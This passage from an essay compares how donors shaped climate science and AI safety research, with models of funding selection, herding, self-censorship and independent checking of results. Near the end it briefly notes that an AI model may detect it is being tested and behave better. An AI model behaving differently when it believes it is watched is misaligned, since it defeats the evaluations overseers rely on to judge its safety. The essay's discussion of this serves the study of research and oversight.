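The true figure is somewhere in between, because the allies did not act as a single group. Kresge concentrated on cities and adaptation, for example, while the Doris Duke foundation paid to protect wildlife. Nisbet cites an earlier study of environmental grants that also found more variety than critics had claimed. After Congress failed in 2010 to pass a bill limiting US emissions, several foundations changed their approach, and smaller ones funded strategies that the large ones had neglected.

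Still, the foundations had some blind spots in common. None of the 2,502 grants promoted nuclear power, and only about $1.3 million went to capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and industry and storing it. *Design to Win* cannot be the only cause, since it had named carbon capture as a priority. Nisbet also points out that these foundations support many academics and nonprofit news organisations, who therefore have reason to criticise them cautiously. (A foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, helped pay for his own study.)

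These selection effects mainly concern what to do about warming. A foundation that prefers wind farms to nuclear plants can distort the debate over energy without changing anyone's estimate of how much the planet will warm. Cases where cause-driven donors paid for research on the danger itself are a better test of whether they exaggerate it.

### Risky Business

In 2013 former hedge fund manager Tom Steyer, New York mayor Michael Bloomberg and former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson started a project to estimate what climate change would cost the American economy. Each gave $500,000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The ‘Risky Business’ Climate Change Team is Picking up Steam*. The Skoll Global Threats Fund and the Rockefeller Family Fund also contributed, and the MacArthur Foundation later gave $1 million. TriplePundit (2014) reported that the founders' organisations would supply staff.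 None of the three founders was a neutral funder of science. Steyer, for instance, spent about $150 million over successive elections to mobilise voters who cared about the climate.

The Risky Business Project commissioned the economic research firm Rhodium Group to lead the analysis. According to Inside Philanthropy's *What's Next for the Dream Team of Donors*, the resulting 2014 report warned of flood damage to more than a million homes and businesses, and of heavy losses for farming, tourism and outdoor work. Rhodium estimated the effects of some risks county by county.

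Critics objected that the project relied on a high-emission scenario they considered implausible. The objection is serious because a researcher can make losses look larger by choosing a pessimistic scenario, without altering any data, and donors who wanted business leaders' attention had little reason to complain. The project's promise of an independent assessment that would "assess risk without dictating solutions" does not answer the objection, since an independent firm can also choose a pessimistic scenario.

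But Rhodium's Trevor Houser told Fortune (2014) that for an average American in an average place "the impact won't be that great", although some places would lose badly. A researcher trying to please alarmed donors would probably have mentioned only the places that would lose badly. The project did later move from measuring risk to recommending policy. In Risky Business Project's *Business Leaders* (2016), the three founders promoted a second report, which called for widespread electrification and clean power.

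### World Weather Attribution

World Weather Attribution is a group of scientists who estimate how much climate change affected a particular heat wave, storm or flood. Climate Central, an American nonprofit, helped launch it. The foundations in Nisbet's sample gave Climate Central about $8.1 million between 2011 and 2015, with the Schmidt Family Foundation as its main supporter. Nisbet counts Climate Central as a news organisation, so the total does not show how much the foundations spent on attribution research.

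The group compares the likelihood of a real event with its likelihood in a simulated world without the extra greenhouse gases. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that such studies turn small changes into large numbers for headlines. It cites research that found climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely but only about one degree hotter.

Both numbers can be correct. Suppose that the temperature of the hottest week of the year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. In the old climate, the chance that this week is at least 3.5°C above its average is about 1 in 4,300 each year. If the whole curve shifts up by 1°C, the chance of a week that hot rises to about 1 in 160, making it 27 times more likely. Scientists who publicise the 27-fold increase and mention the 1°C further down have chosen the more alarming way to describe their result, but they have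 not exaggerated it. This is closer to the accommodation reading of the charge than to dishonesty.

The essay also objects that nobody can observe a world without emissions, and that the IPCC has not detected a clear global increase in hurricanes, droughts or floods. The IPCC finding is a good reason for caution about those events, but it is a weaker objection to the Indian study, because the essay accepts that climate change has made heat waves and heavy rain measurably more intense. In such cases, attribution studies agree with separate evidence.

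Friederike Otto, who co-founded the group, has said that event attribution was "originally suggested with the courts in mind", and lawyers now use it in many lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. Myles Allen, a pioneer of the method, gave a more scientific reason, complaining that climate scientists kept discussing the twenty-second century "rather than what's happening now". Both are reasons to study a given flood, but neither implies what the answer should be. Still, a donor who wants to see oil companies in court has a reason to pay for more of these studies.

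### Who paid for the basic research

The case that greenhouse gases warm the planet depends very little on climate foundations. Public agencies had paid for the basic science before these foundations arrived, and the foundations spent most of their money on acting on the results. Charles David Keeling had been recording carbon dioxide in the air since the 1950s. James Hansen, who ran a NASA institute that compiled long temperature records and built climate models, warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988, three years before donors created the Energy Foundation.

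In AI safety the order was nearly the reverse. Campos and Schiff trace the field to a few private donors who supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name. The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, then turned to its dangers around 2005. Together with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, it developed much of the field's vocabulary, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Researchers and policymakers still use these ideas.

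Open Philanthropy later paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and had given the field about $330 million by 2023. At first, there were hardly any university programmes or professional credentials that its grantmakers could use to identify good researchers. Campos and Schiff also report a criticism that only a minority of the two early institutes' members had a background in technical AI research, so the institutes' concepts might not fit real systems.

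None of this shows that the early researchers were wrong. If the danger was real and governments were slow to see it, private donors would have had to pay first. Donors also didn't pay for all the early work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at AI companies and universities, helped bring the subject into mainstream research. But AI safety has no equivalent of Keeling's measurements, a long record begun before the donors arrived by people with no stake in the cause. Readers who distrust climate foundations can read that older science instead, but the alternatives to donor-funded AI safety research are newer government work and research by the companies that build the systems.

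Campos and Schiff suggest that one reason for the difference is that early AI safety advocates treated the danger as a technical problem, so their donors paid researchers to solve it, while climate campaigners treated warming as a social problem and their donors paid for campaigns. The technical approach left AI safety without a broad public movement and dependent on a few rich donors, a weakness that the collapse of FTX exposed. Campos and Schiff think that having many small donors would make the field more resilient.

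### Closeness to industry

In Nisbet's sample, climate foundations spent $42 million on opposing coal. AI safety donors have been on much friendlier terms with the industry they worry about. Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to him. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million when OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

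Critics still say that grant helped OpenAI speed up the development of dangerous technology. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. If so, the grant made little difference to the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over safety. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff compare the field's social ties with AI companies to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives, and worry that such ties could discourage donors from supporting work that AI companies would find hostile. That would reduce alarm about AI, and money from AI shares might have the same effect.

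The contrast with climate is only partial, because some climate foundations also funded groups that worked with industry. Hewlett and Bloomberg gave a combined $5.2 million to the Environmental Defense Fund for work on making natural gas cleaner and safer, and the group partnered with gas companies on some of its research into gas leaks. Critics also accused the Energy Foundation of favouring the electricity industry over consumer groups. But climate donors who disliked such partnerships could instead support organisations that opposed the industry outright, and several did.

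### Knowing whether a grant worked

A climate foundation can compare its goals with measured emissions. *Design to Win* set a target in gigatons, and anyone can check how far the world is from meeting it. Showing that a particular grant helped is harder. For example, foundations paid the Sierra Club to campaign against coal plants, but cheap natural gas was also driving those plants out of business.

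AI safety donors don't even have an equivalent of the emissions figure. As Campos and Schiff point out, extinction could happen only once, and if it never happens, nobody can tell whether the grants prevented it. Donors therefore rely on indirect signs of success, such as a company adopting a safety method, and they need a theory about AI to decide whether a sign is good or bad. Donors with different theories can disagree about whether the same grant reduced the danger or increased it.

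This gives the donor's original beliefs more influence than they would have in a field with frequent, measurable results. A climate donor who backs the wrong policy may see emissions keep rising and change course, whereas an AI safety donor may keep funding a mistaken research programme for years because nothing observable contradicts the theory behind it. Even the people running a programme may be unable to judge it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Tallinn's fund supports, closed one of its main programmes partly because it was seriously unsure whether the programme had done more good than harm.

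## How funding can tilt a field without dishonest researchers

A funder that cannot measure whether its grants reduced a danger still has to decide whom to support next. If it tends to keep funding researchers whose findings match its expectations, the field's findings will drift towards those expectations, even if everyone reports exactly what they found. The choice of topics can have a similar effect, as can newcomers copying whatever gets funded and researchers keeping their doubts to themselves.

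### Renewal of grants

Suppose 100 researchers study a possible catastrophe. Fifty use a method that gives a high-risk result 60% of the time, and the other fifty use one that gives a high-risk result 40% of the time. One funder supports all of them, and after each round it renews only those who reported high risk. It then fills the empty places with newcomers who use the two methods in the same proportions as the renewed researchers.

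In the first round the funder renews 30 researchers from the first group and 20 from the second. The 50 newcomers divide the same way, so the second round starts with 60 researchers using the first method and 40 using the second. In general, if the methods report high risk with probabilities *a* and *b*, the first method's share of the places after *n* rounds is

*a*ⁿ / (*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ)

| Rounds completed | Places held by the first method | Reports of high risk |
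|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 54% |
| 3 | 77% | 55% |
| 4 | 84% | 57% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% |

After five rounds, a survey would find the field close to agreement on which method to use, even though nobody changed a result. The share of findings that report high risk has moved much less, from 50% to 58%, and cannot go above 60%, because the first method reports high risk only 60% of the time. Selection distorts findings badly only when the methods' results differ widely. If the two methods reported high risk 90% and 10% of the time, two rounds would give the first method 99% of the places and raise the share of high-risk findings to 89%.

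The result also depends on which researchers the funder renews. If it renewed half of those who reported low risk as well, the first method would hold 66% of the places after five rounds instead of 88%. If a sole funder renewed only researchers who reported low risk, the second method would hold 88% of the places and reports of high risk would fall to 42%.

If two funders with opposite rules each pay for half the field and refill their own places, then after five rounds researchers using the first method fill 88% of one funder's places and 12% of the other's. The field is still evenly split, although each funder's grantees look nearly unanimous.

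That balance depends on the two funders being the same size. If the funder that prefers alarming findings paid for 72% of the places, which was Coefficient Giving's share of the AI safety philanthropy on Manifund's list in 2025, the first method would end up with 67% of the field. If the smaller funder ignored findings instead of rewarding reassuring ones, the figure would be 78%. There is no evidence that Coefficient Giving renews grants this way, so these figures illustrate only the effect of size.

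Either method in the example could also be the better one. If the danger is real and the second method tends to miss it, the funder has improved the field, though for a bad reason.

### Choice of people

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that selection of this kind helped cause a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became more regular, which could be measured in days or weeks, while survival took years to measure.

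Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle later identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still held views the companies liked kept their funding, published a great deal and joined government advisory panels. Their way of measuring success became the default, even for researchers who took no industry money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

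The field went wrong even though Morganroth could truthfully have said that the companies' funding for his work had not changed his views.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which nobody can be corrupt. Twenty simulated researchers compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. In each round the researchers run trials of whichever option they think is better, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better to some than to others. Now and then a newcomer replaces someone and copies an existing researcher's method, and those who run the most trials are the most likely to be copied. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is.

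Even a little company money made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money reduced the likelihood further. The effect occurs only when researchers use different methods, productive researchers gain influence, and the funder can choose whom to support. If everyone used the same method, the company would have no reason to favour one researcher over another.

A second, impartial funder made the group less accurate if it rewarded productivity. Suppose it supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, and two researchers can each run 60. The company pays for 20 more trials by the researcher whose method it likes. That researcher runs 80 and qualifies for the second grant, while the equally capable colleague gets nothing. The impartial funder improved the group's accuracy only when it ignored company-funded trials in deciding who qualified.

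This result weakens the case for simply adding donors to AI safety. A new donor who backed the groups with the longest publication lists would often be choosing groups that were productive because Coefficient Giving had funded them.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance which methods will favour its drug, whereas a real funder has to learn this from results. They built a model with 100 researchers in which the company starts without this knowledge. It becomes more likely to fund researchers whose results favour its drug and less likely to fund the rest, and it makes half its choices at random so that it keeps learning. Over 400 rounds, the company could still prevent the researchers from agreeing on the truth. When their methods varied enough, it could move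 them to the opposite conclusion.

Adding a funder that chose researchers at random made the company's task harder. But either funder in this model can support any number of researchers, so the random funder has far more money than any real lottery would. The article recommends only that funders explore lotteries, and notes that most real schemes first screen out weak proposals.

The same article describes a pattern in medicine that fits this account. Company-sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than independent trials do, even though their quality is at least as good on the usual measures. Checking each trial for errors would therefore mostly miss the bias.

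A drug company profits from a drug that looks effective, at least until the truth comes out, but an AI safety philanthropy that wants to prevent a catastrophe wastes its money if the catastrophe was never likely. The philanthropy therefore has a reason to correct its mistakes. Still, the models show that a funder can do harm without a bad motive, because the result depends on whom it funds, not why. A funder that sincerely but wrongly regards one method as better science would distort the field just as much.

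### Choice of topic

Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* models a single funder that decides which projects go ahead. Each square on a large grid is a possible project, and its height represents the value of what a researcher would find there. Similar projects are next to each other. Researchers who finish a project try to move to the best neighbouring square, but they can continue only if the funder picks them from a pool that also contains newcomers.

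Avin compares several ways of choosing which proposals to fund. Under a simplified form of peer review, the funder can judge only proposals within two squares of work that someone has already done, and it funds the best of those. Under a lottery, it chooses at random. Avin based the two-square limit partly on a study of real reviewers, who gave their highest scores to proposals in which about half the key terms were new and much lower scores to those in which more than 70% were.

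Over 50 simulated years on large grids, the lottery produced much more valuable results than peer review because it sent people to places that reviewers could not see. A mixed system, which gave half the money to the best familiar proposals and half by lottery to unfamiliar ones, also beat peer review. Peer review improved when reviewers could see further, but the mixed system did better even when they could see four or five squares.

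Some of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. In the model, all researchers are equally skilled and nobody gets better with experience, so giving a project to a novice has no disadvantage. Avin warns that a single idealised model should not directly shape policy.

Nothing in Avin's model represents good or bad news. A funder who stays close to familiar work can miss a neglected danger as easily as a neglected reason for calm, so the direction of the error depends on where the field began. Much of the early work in climate science consisted of measurements by public agencies, while a few worried donors and institutes chose many of the first projects in AI safety. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 2025 list of research areas favoured those its evaluators already knew, which is a mild case of the same preference for familiar work. But unlike the funder in Avin's model, it could also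 ask someone for a project that nobody had proposed.

### Imitation and herding

Researchers can also follow one another without any funder choosing between them. *Causes and Consequences of the Climate Science Boom*, by Butos and McQuade, argues that this happened in climate science. The paper borrows the economic concept of a "Big Player", someone so large and so free of normal market discipline that other people watch them instead of the underlying facts. The usual example is a central bank. Traders busy guessing its next move pay less attention to how well companies are doing.

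Butos and McQuade identify government agencies and the IPCC as Big Players in climate science. The agencies dominate funding, and the IPCC has great influence over what counts as settled. They object that governments appoint the IPCC's scientists, that politicians edit its summaries, and that its authors set their confidence levels by discussion and compromise. In their view this gives young researchers a reason to herd, because they may lose their careers if they reject the common view and turn out to be wrong, but will have plenty of company if they accept it and it proves mistaken.

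Reliable evidence can overcome that incentive, because dissenters who were right eventually gain reputation from it. Suppose a young researcher loses 5 units of reputation by dissenting now and gains 20 if the evidence later proves them right. If they think the common view has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the evidence is certain to settle the question during their career, they can expect to gain 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 5 units by dissenting. If the evidence has only a one in five chance of settling it in that time, they can expect to lose 3 units (0.5 × 0.2 × 20 − 5 = −3), and silence is the better choice.

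The argument therefore depends on how strong the climate evidence is. Butos and McQuade think it is too weak to settle the matter, because the climate is complex and scientists understand its feedbacks poorly. They call widespread agreement among climate scientists a predictable result of herding, but strong evidence would also have produced agreement, so we can't tell from the agreement which of the two caused it. The IPCC also gives no research grants, so it can influence researchers only through its reputation.

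Unlike many critics of climate funding, they also concede that funding "by itself" is not the problem, even when it favours one hypothesis. It becomes a problem when it protects work from the criticism that would normally weed out mistakes.

Parts of this theory fit AI safety better than climate science. Coefficient Giving has more discretion than any single climate agency and provides a larger share of its field's philanthropic funding than NASA does of funding for American climate research. Climate scientists also get new temperature measurements every month, while someone who says AI will not cause an existential catastrophe may not be vindicated in their lifetime, since others can always reply that the danger is still ahead. But sceptics about AI risk can be welcomed outside the field, including by AI companies and politicians, so they lose less by dissenting than they would if safety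 researchers were their only audience.

### Bias at several stages

Patrick Michaels, who had described how pressure might pass from Congress down to individual scientists, later co-wrote a broader catalogue of the ways federal money could bias research. *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?* (Wojick and Michaels, 2015), a Cato Institute working paper, covers fifteen practices, from setting budgets to publicising results. Wojick and Michaels use climate change for their examples but say they make "no specific allegations" of their own. They also say that such bias is often honest, because scientists normally defend the ideas their field accepts.

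Their definition of funding-induced bias requires that "the prospect of funding influences the result" in a way that benefits the funder. Read strictly, this leaves out the pure selection effect, because the researchers in the worked example never think about their next grant and no individual result changes.

The paper's most useful idea is what Wojick and Michaels call cascading amplification. Congress gives an agency a biased budget, and the agency issues several biased calls for proposals. Each call leads to several biased projects, and each project produces articles and press releases that journalists exaggerate, so one budget decision could lead to hundreds of alarming news stories.

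Volume alone does not make a field more biased. If half the projects report danger and every project leads to ten news stories, half the stories will report danger too. The slant grows only if the people who pass findings on prefer alarming ones. If they passed on alarming findings 1.5 times as readily as reassuring ones at each of five stages, an even split would become 88% alarming, by the same arithmetic as the five rounds of renewal. A modest preference at each stage could therefore produce a large distortion without anyone behaving badly.

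Wojick and Michaels suggest ways to measure this bias, such as counting hyped words that appear in a press release but not in the paper it describes. That would be a fair test in either field. Their claim that specific allegations may be the strongest evidence of bias is less convincing, because climate science has powerful opponents and would attract allegations whether or not it was biased. The same is now true of AI safety.

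### Self-censorship in climate publishing

In *I Left Out the Full Truth to Get My Climate Change Paper Published*, a 2023 essay for The Free Press, the climate scientist Patrick Brown described how he had shaped his own work. Six days earlier, he and seven colleagues had published a paper in *Nature* estimating that human-caused warming had made extreme daily growth of wildfires in California 25% more frequent on average.

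Brown wrote that he had studied only the effect of warming, and left out factors like forest management and fires that people start, because he thought a fuller analysis would be less likely to get into *Nature*. He had also chosen to report the change in the risk of extreme fires because that usually gives bigger numbers than simpler measures such as extra acres burned. He did not disown the paper, and in the Breakthrough Institute's *Correcting the Record Regarding My Essay in The Free Press* he stressed that the paper was honest about what it left out.

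The published reviews of the paper count against Brown's account. According to Carbon Brief's *Scientists pour cold water on claims of ‘journal bias’* (2023), two of the three reviewers did not recommend publishing the first version, and both criticised its narrow scope. One said it left out factors such as vegetation, firefighting and the causes of ignition. Brown and his co-authors replied that including every factor would be very difficult and that the effect of warming alone was a cleaner question. Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, denied that the journal had a preferred narrative and pointed to recent papers that did not fit one. She told E&E News that Brown's claims were demonstrably false.

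Brown answered that exceptions do not show that both kinds of paper have an equal chance. He also said that a study isolating a factor other than climate would have had much more trouble getting into a leading journal. Steven Davis, one of his co-authors, replied that "we don't know whether a different paper would have been rejected", and the co-authors told *Nature* that they did not share Brown's view. The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt said that nobody had done anything to Brown, who had censored himself. That is true, but Brown was describing self-censorship. The dispute is over whether he had good reason to expect a rejection.

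Brown offered more evidence in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Social Feedback Loops That Constrain Climate Science*. In 2018 he sent *Nature* an analysis concluding that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature targets would cost the world economy more than it saved through 2100. The editors rejected it without sending it to reviewers, and a version later appeared in *PLOS ONE*. But by Brown's own figure, *Nature* rejects about 92% of the papers it receives. Even if a biased editor were certain to reject such a paper, an unbiased one probably would too, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of bias.

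Brown's survey of published work is more informative. He classified 50 prominent climate papers from *Science* and *Nature* and judged that almost three-quarters encouraged faster cuts in emissions, while none focused on the risks of overly strict energy policy. As with Michaels's earlier count, there is no record of what researchers submitted, so editors may have rejected such papers or scientists may never have written them. Brown also classified the papers himself, after forming his opinion. The surveys of self-censorship he cites cover academics in general, 34% of whom reported pressure from peers to avoid controversial research.

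Brown's testimony is mainly about journals, but it also involves funding. He was a new assistant professor when he began the work, and he said he wanted to improve his chances of winning grants and tenure. A paper in *Nature* helps with both. If grant reviewers reward papers in famous journals, the editors' preferences can influence who gets public money without any funding agency sharing them. Brown has since left academia for the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes technological solutions to environmental problems. He says he feels much less pressure there, though an organisation with a cause can also prefer some findings to others.

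### Warnings about funders in existential risk studies

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the main approaches to studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They objected in particular to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which relies on moral views that most people do not hold. The paper became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

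In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that they had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people, often senior scholars in the field, had tried to stop publication. They told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost researchers their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Others privately thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write themselves.

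Several people involved in funding replied under the post. One said criticism of this kind would not count as a "black mark" in any funding decision they made. Another said whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas in effective altruism.

These replies are reassuring about what the funders intended, but they do not contradict the testimony. The senior scholars could have sincerely feared a punishment that no funder had planned, and their fear would still have discouraged criticism. The effects of self-censorship are also hard to measure, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write. A funder can make such fears less plausible by paying critics, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2023 prizes.

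One commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it, and said that funders may reasonably stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments. That principle is fair, but a funder applying it has to distinguish bad arguments from unwelcome ones, which is hardest when an argument attacks the funder's own assumptions.

Cremer and Kemp took existential risk seriously and wanted the field to study it differently. They complained of pressure that protected a particular way of thinking about catastrophe and the people associated with it, not of funders rewarding alarm. That pressure could suppress an unfamiliar warning as easily as a reassuring result.

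Both cases are good evidence that some researchers feel pressure, but they don't show how much that pressure changed the findings of a whole field. Brown and Cremer chose to speak up, and colleagues who felt no pressure had little reason to write essays about it.

### Which assumptions hold in each field

The worked example assumes that renewal depends on the finding, which is doubtful for much of climate science. The National Science Foundation's two criteria do not include whether an applicant's last result was alarming, and institutions such as the Met Office do not have to win a new grant for each study. Individual reviewers may still punish a result they dislike, as Lindzen says they did in Reginald Newell's case, but many of them would have to do so repeatedly to produce anything like the figures in the table.

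Coefficient Giving has no published rule that ties renewal to findings either. But it keeps its reasons for approving a particular grant internal, so an outsider could not tell whether a reassuring result had counted against the researcher who reported it.

In AI safety, funders are more likely to introduce bias when they choose whom to fund than when they decide which grants to renew. A funder that asks applicants how they would make a catastrophe less likely favours people who expect one, before anyone has a result to report. Such a funder is more like the drug companies that chose Morganroth than the funder in the worked example.

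Job security also differs between the two fields. A professor with tenure can lose a grant and keep a salary, which makes dissent much safer, though tenure does not pay for assistants or computing time. It doesn't protect researchers who have not yet earned it, as Brown's account shows, and Ben Santer had no such protection when his laboratory lost money for his work. Some AI safety researchers also have tenure, but a job at a nonprofit usually lasts only as long as the organisation can raise money. Staff on a three-year grant have some freedom to publish an unwelcome result in the first year but less in the third, when the grant is close to ending.

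The last assumption, that a rejected researcher has nowhere else to go, is closer to true in AI safety than in climate science. Cremer called for breaking up the big funding bodies and making organisations less dependent on technology billionaires. Holman and Bruner's results suggest that this would work only if the new funders chose differently from the old. A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute may therefore add more balance than another foundation with the same advisers, because the institute's main budget does not depend on what any philanthropist believes about AI.

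## Who can check the results

Biased selection of researchers does the most harm when nobody outside the selected group can test its findings. The best independent replicators have their own money, data, methods and staff. A second team with its own money can contradict the first team's funder without fear, but if it uses the same faulty measurements, it will probably repeat the same mistake.

Suppose *n* teams estimate the same quantity, all with the same typical error, and ρ is the correlation between any two teams' errors. Averaging their estimates then helps as much as averaging

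*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

fully independent estimates. This is the earlier formula for funders who lose money together, with equal shares and with errors in place of incomes. Five teams count as five when ρ is 0, as 2.3 when it is 0.3, and as about 1.2 when it is 0.8. In the last case, no number of teams can count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.25.

The correlation ρ is between the teams' errors, not their findings, since five teams may all report warming because the planet is warming. Nobody knows the exact truth against which to measure the errors, so ρ usually has to be guessed from what the teams have in common.

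### Separate records of the Earth's temperature

NASA, NOAA, the Japan Meteorological Agency, and the Met Office (jointly with the University of East Anglia) each keep a record of surface temperatures going back to the nineteenth century. Berkeley Earth, a replication partly funded by sceptical donors, keeps a fifth. All five show that the world has warmed by more than 1°C since then.

The five global temperature records count as fewer than five independent checks because they use many of the same weather stations and ship logs. NASA also takes its ocean temperatures from NOAA, and Congress funds both agencies. The records' methods differ more than their data. For years NASA estimated temperatures in the gaps between Arctic stations, while the Met Office left the gaps blank. The Arctic was warming especially fast, so the Met Office's record rose more slowly than NASA's.

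Satellites provide a more independent check. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy, later colleagues at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, published a temperature record based on satellite measurements of microwaves from oxygen in the atmosphere. Both are prominent sceptics of the view that warming will be dangerous, and US government agencies have paid for their work. The record covers the lowest several kilometres of the atmosphere, so it need not match surface records exactly.

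Early versions of Spencer and Christy's satellite temperature record showed little or no warming, and critics of climate science often cited them. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites were slowly losing height, which created a false cooling trend in the data. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that Spencer and Christy had wrongly corrected for changes in the time of day at which the satellites passed overhead. Spencer and Christy accepted this, and their estimate of the warming trend rose from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade. It has since reached about 0.15°C, compared with about 0.2°C at the surface. Researchers with opposite expectations and different instruments now agree that warming is happening, though they still disagree about its speed.

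Climate models are harder to check because nobody can yet measure the temperature in 2100. Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project has asked modelling groups around the world to run the same experiments and put the results in a public archive. Different governments support the groups, but the groups share ideas and sometimes computer code. In a 2011 paper, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 models provided only as much variety as about eight independent ones. In the formula above, a correlation of just 0.09 is enough to make 24 models equivalent to about eight independent ones.

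The archive also lets outsiders find models that exaggerate. In the round used for the IPCC's 2021 report, some models simulated much faster warming than past temperatures support. The models' estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C. The IPCC combined several kinds of evidence instead of averaging the models, and gave a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C.

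### The dispute over the warming "hiatus"

In 2013 the IPCC reported that the Earth's surface had warmed by about 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, less than half the rate since 1951. Critics called this a hiatus and took it as evidence that scientists had overestimated the effect of greenhouse gases.

In June 2015 Thomas Karl, who ran the climate data centre at NOAA, a US government agency, and eight colleagues published a revised version of the agency's temperature record in *Science*. The revision raised the warming trend for 1998 to 2012 from 0.039°C to 0.086°C per decade. The revised trend for 2000 to 2014 was 0.116°C per decade, almost the same as in the second half of the twentieth century.

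Most of the change came from the oceans. Ships usually measure water piped into a warm engine room, while buoys measure the sea directly. Karl's team found that ships read about 0.12°C warmer on average. Buoys had become much more common, and if their share of the readings rises from 10% to 60%, the average falls by 0.06°C even when the sea has not changed. The team corrected for this difference and gave the more precise buoys more weight. It also continued to correct for changes in how ships took their measurements, and this correction affected the trend most.

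Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, demanded the NOAA scientists' internal emails. The agency refused but pointed out that the data were already public.

The best-known complaint came from John Bates, who had recently retired from Karl's data centre at NOAA. In February 2017 he wrote on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog that Karl had rushed out the paper to influence climate policy before the land data had gone through the agency's procedures for testing and archiving. He also accused Karl of putting a "thumb on the scale" when making scientific choices. The *Mail on Sunday* presented his account as evidence that manipulated data had duped world leaders. Within days Bates told E&E News that the paper had failed to disclose everything it should have, and that the issue was not data tampering. Britain's press regulator later ruled that the newspaper's article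 was significantly misleading.

In January 2017, a month before Bates's post, Zeke Hausfather and five colleagues published an outside test of the revised ocean record in *Science Advances*. To avoid mixing ship and buoy readings, they built separate records from buoys, satellites, and Argo floats, which are robotic instruments that drift through the ocean and surface to transmit their readings. NOAA's revised record closely matched these records, while its old one showed slower warming. The revision had raised the ocean warming trend over roughly two decades from 0.07°C to 0.12°C per decade. The British and Japanese ocean records also seemed to understate recent warming.

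The buoys were the least independent part of the test because NOAA had used buoys too. But NOAA's revised record did not use the floats or the satellites, so an error in how NOAA handled ship data could not have affected the float and satellite readings. Hausfather's team also did not need NOAA's permission, so Smith's fight over emails was largely irrelevant to whether the trend was right.

The test did not settle all of Bates's complaints. He was mostly concerned with the land data and how NOAA had documented them, and he could have been right about that even though the ocean correction was sound. Scientists could also still disagree about what the corrected figures meant. In 2016 a group that included Ben Santer and Michael Mann, neither a sceptic, argued that warming really had slowed in the early 2000s compared with the preceding decades and with model forecasts.

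NOAA's adjustments to its temperature data, taken as a whole, reduce the warming since the 1880s, which would be odd if its scientists were adjusting data to create alarm. The reduction comes from correcting old ocean measurements. Sailors once hauled up seawater in buckets, and the water cooled before they measured it, so the correction raises the early ocean temperatures.

### Obstacles to repeating an AI result

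Hausfather could work from public measurements. Someone who wants to test a claim about the most capable AI systems usually depends on the company that built them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their best models, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outsiders can send requests to a released model, but they cannot inspect its training, and they may see only a summary of its reasoning.

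Companies can also control what a reviewer publishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

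A company's right to veto reviews matters even if the company rarely uses it, because readers never see the reviews it blocks. If ten reviews are harsh and ten are mild, and companies block half of the harsh ones, only a third of the published reviews will be harsh. This selection would make AI look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the bias that critics allege.

Cost is another obstacle, since thorough testing can mean running a model for millions of words. Models also change quickly, and the company may have replaced or withdrawn one by the time an outside team has repeated an experiment on it. Climate scientists, by contrast, can go back to the temperature records for 1998 as often as they need.

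Finally, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Climate scientists don't have this problem when they measure sea temperature, though their thermometers have many other faults.

Several kinds of organisation can do some checking:

| Checker | Advantage | Main weakness |
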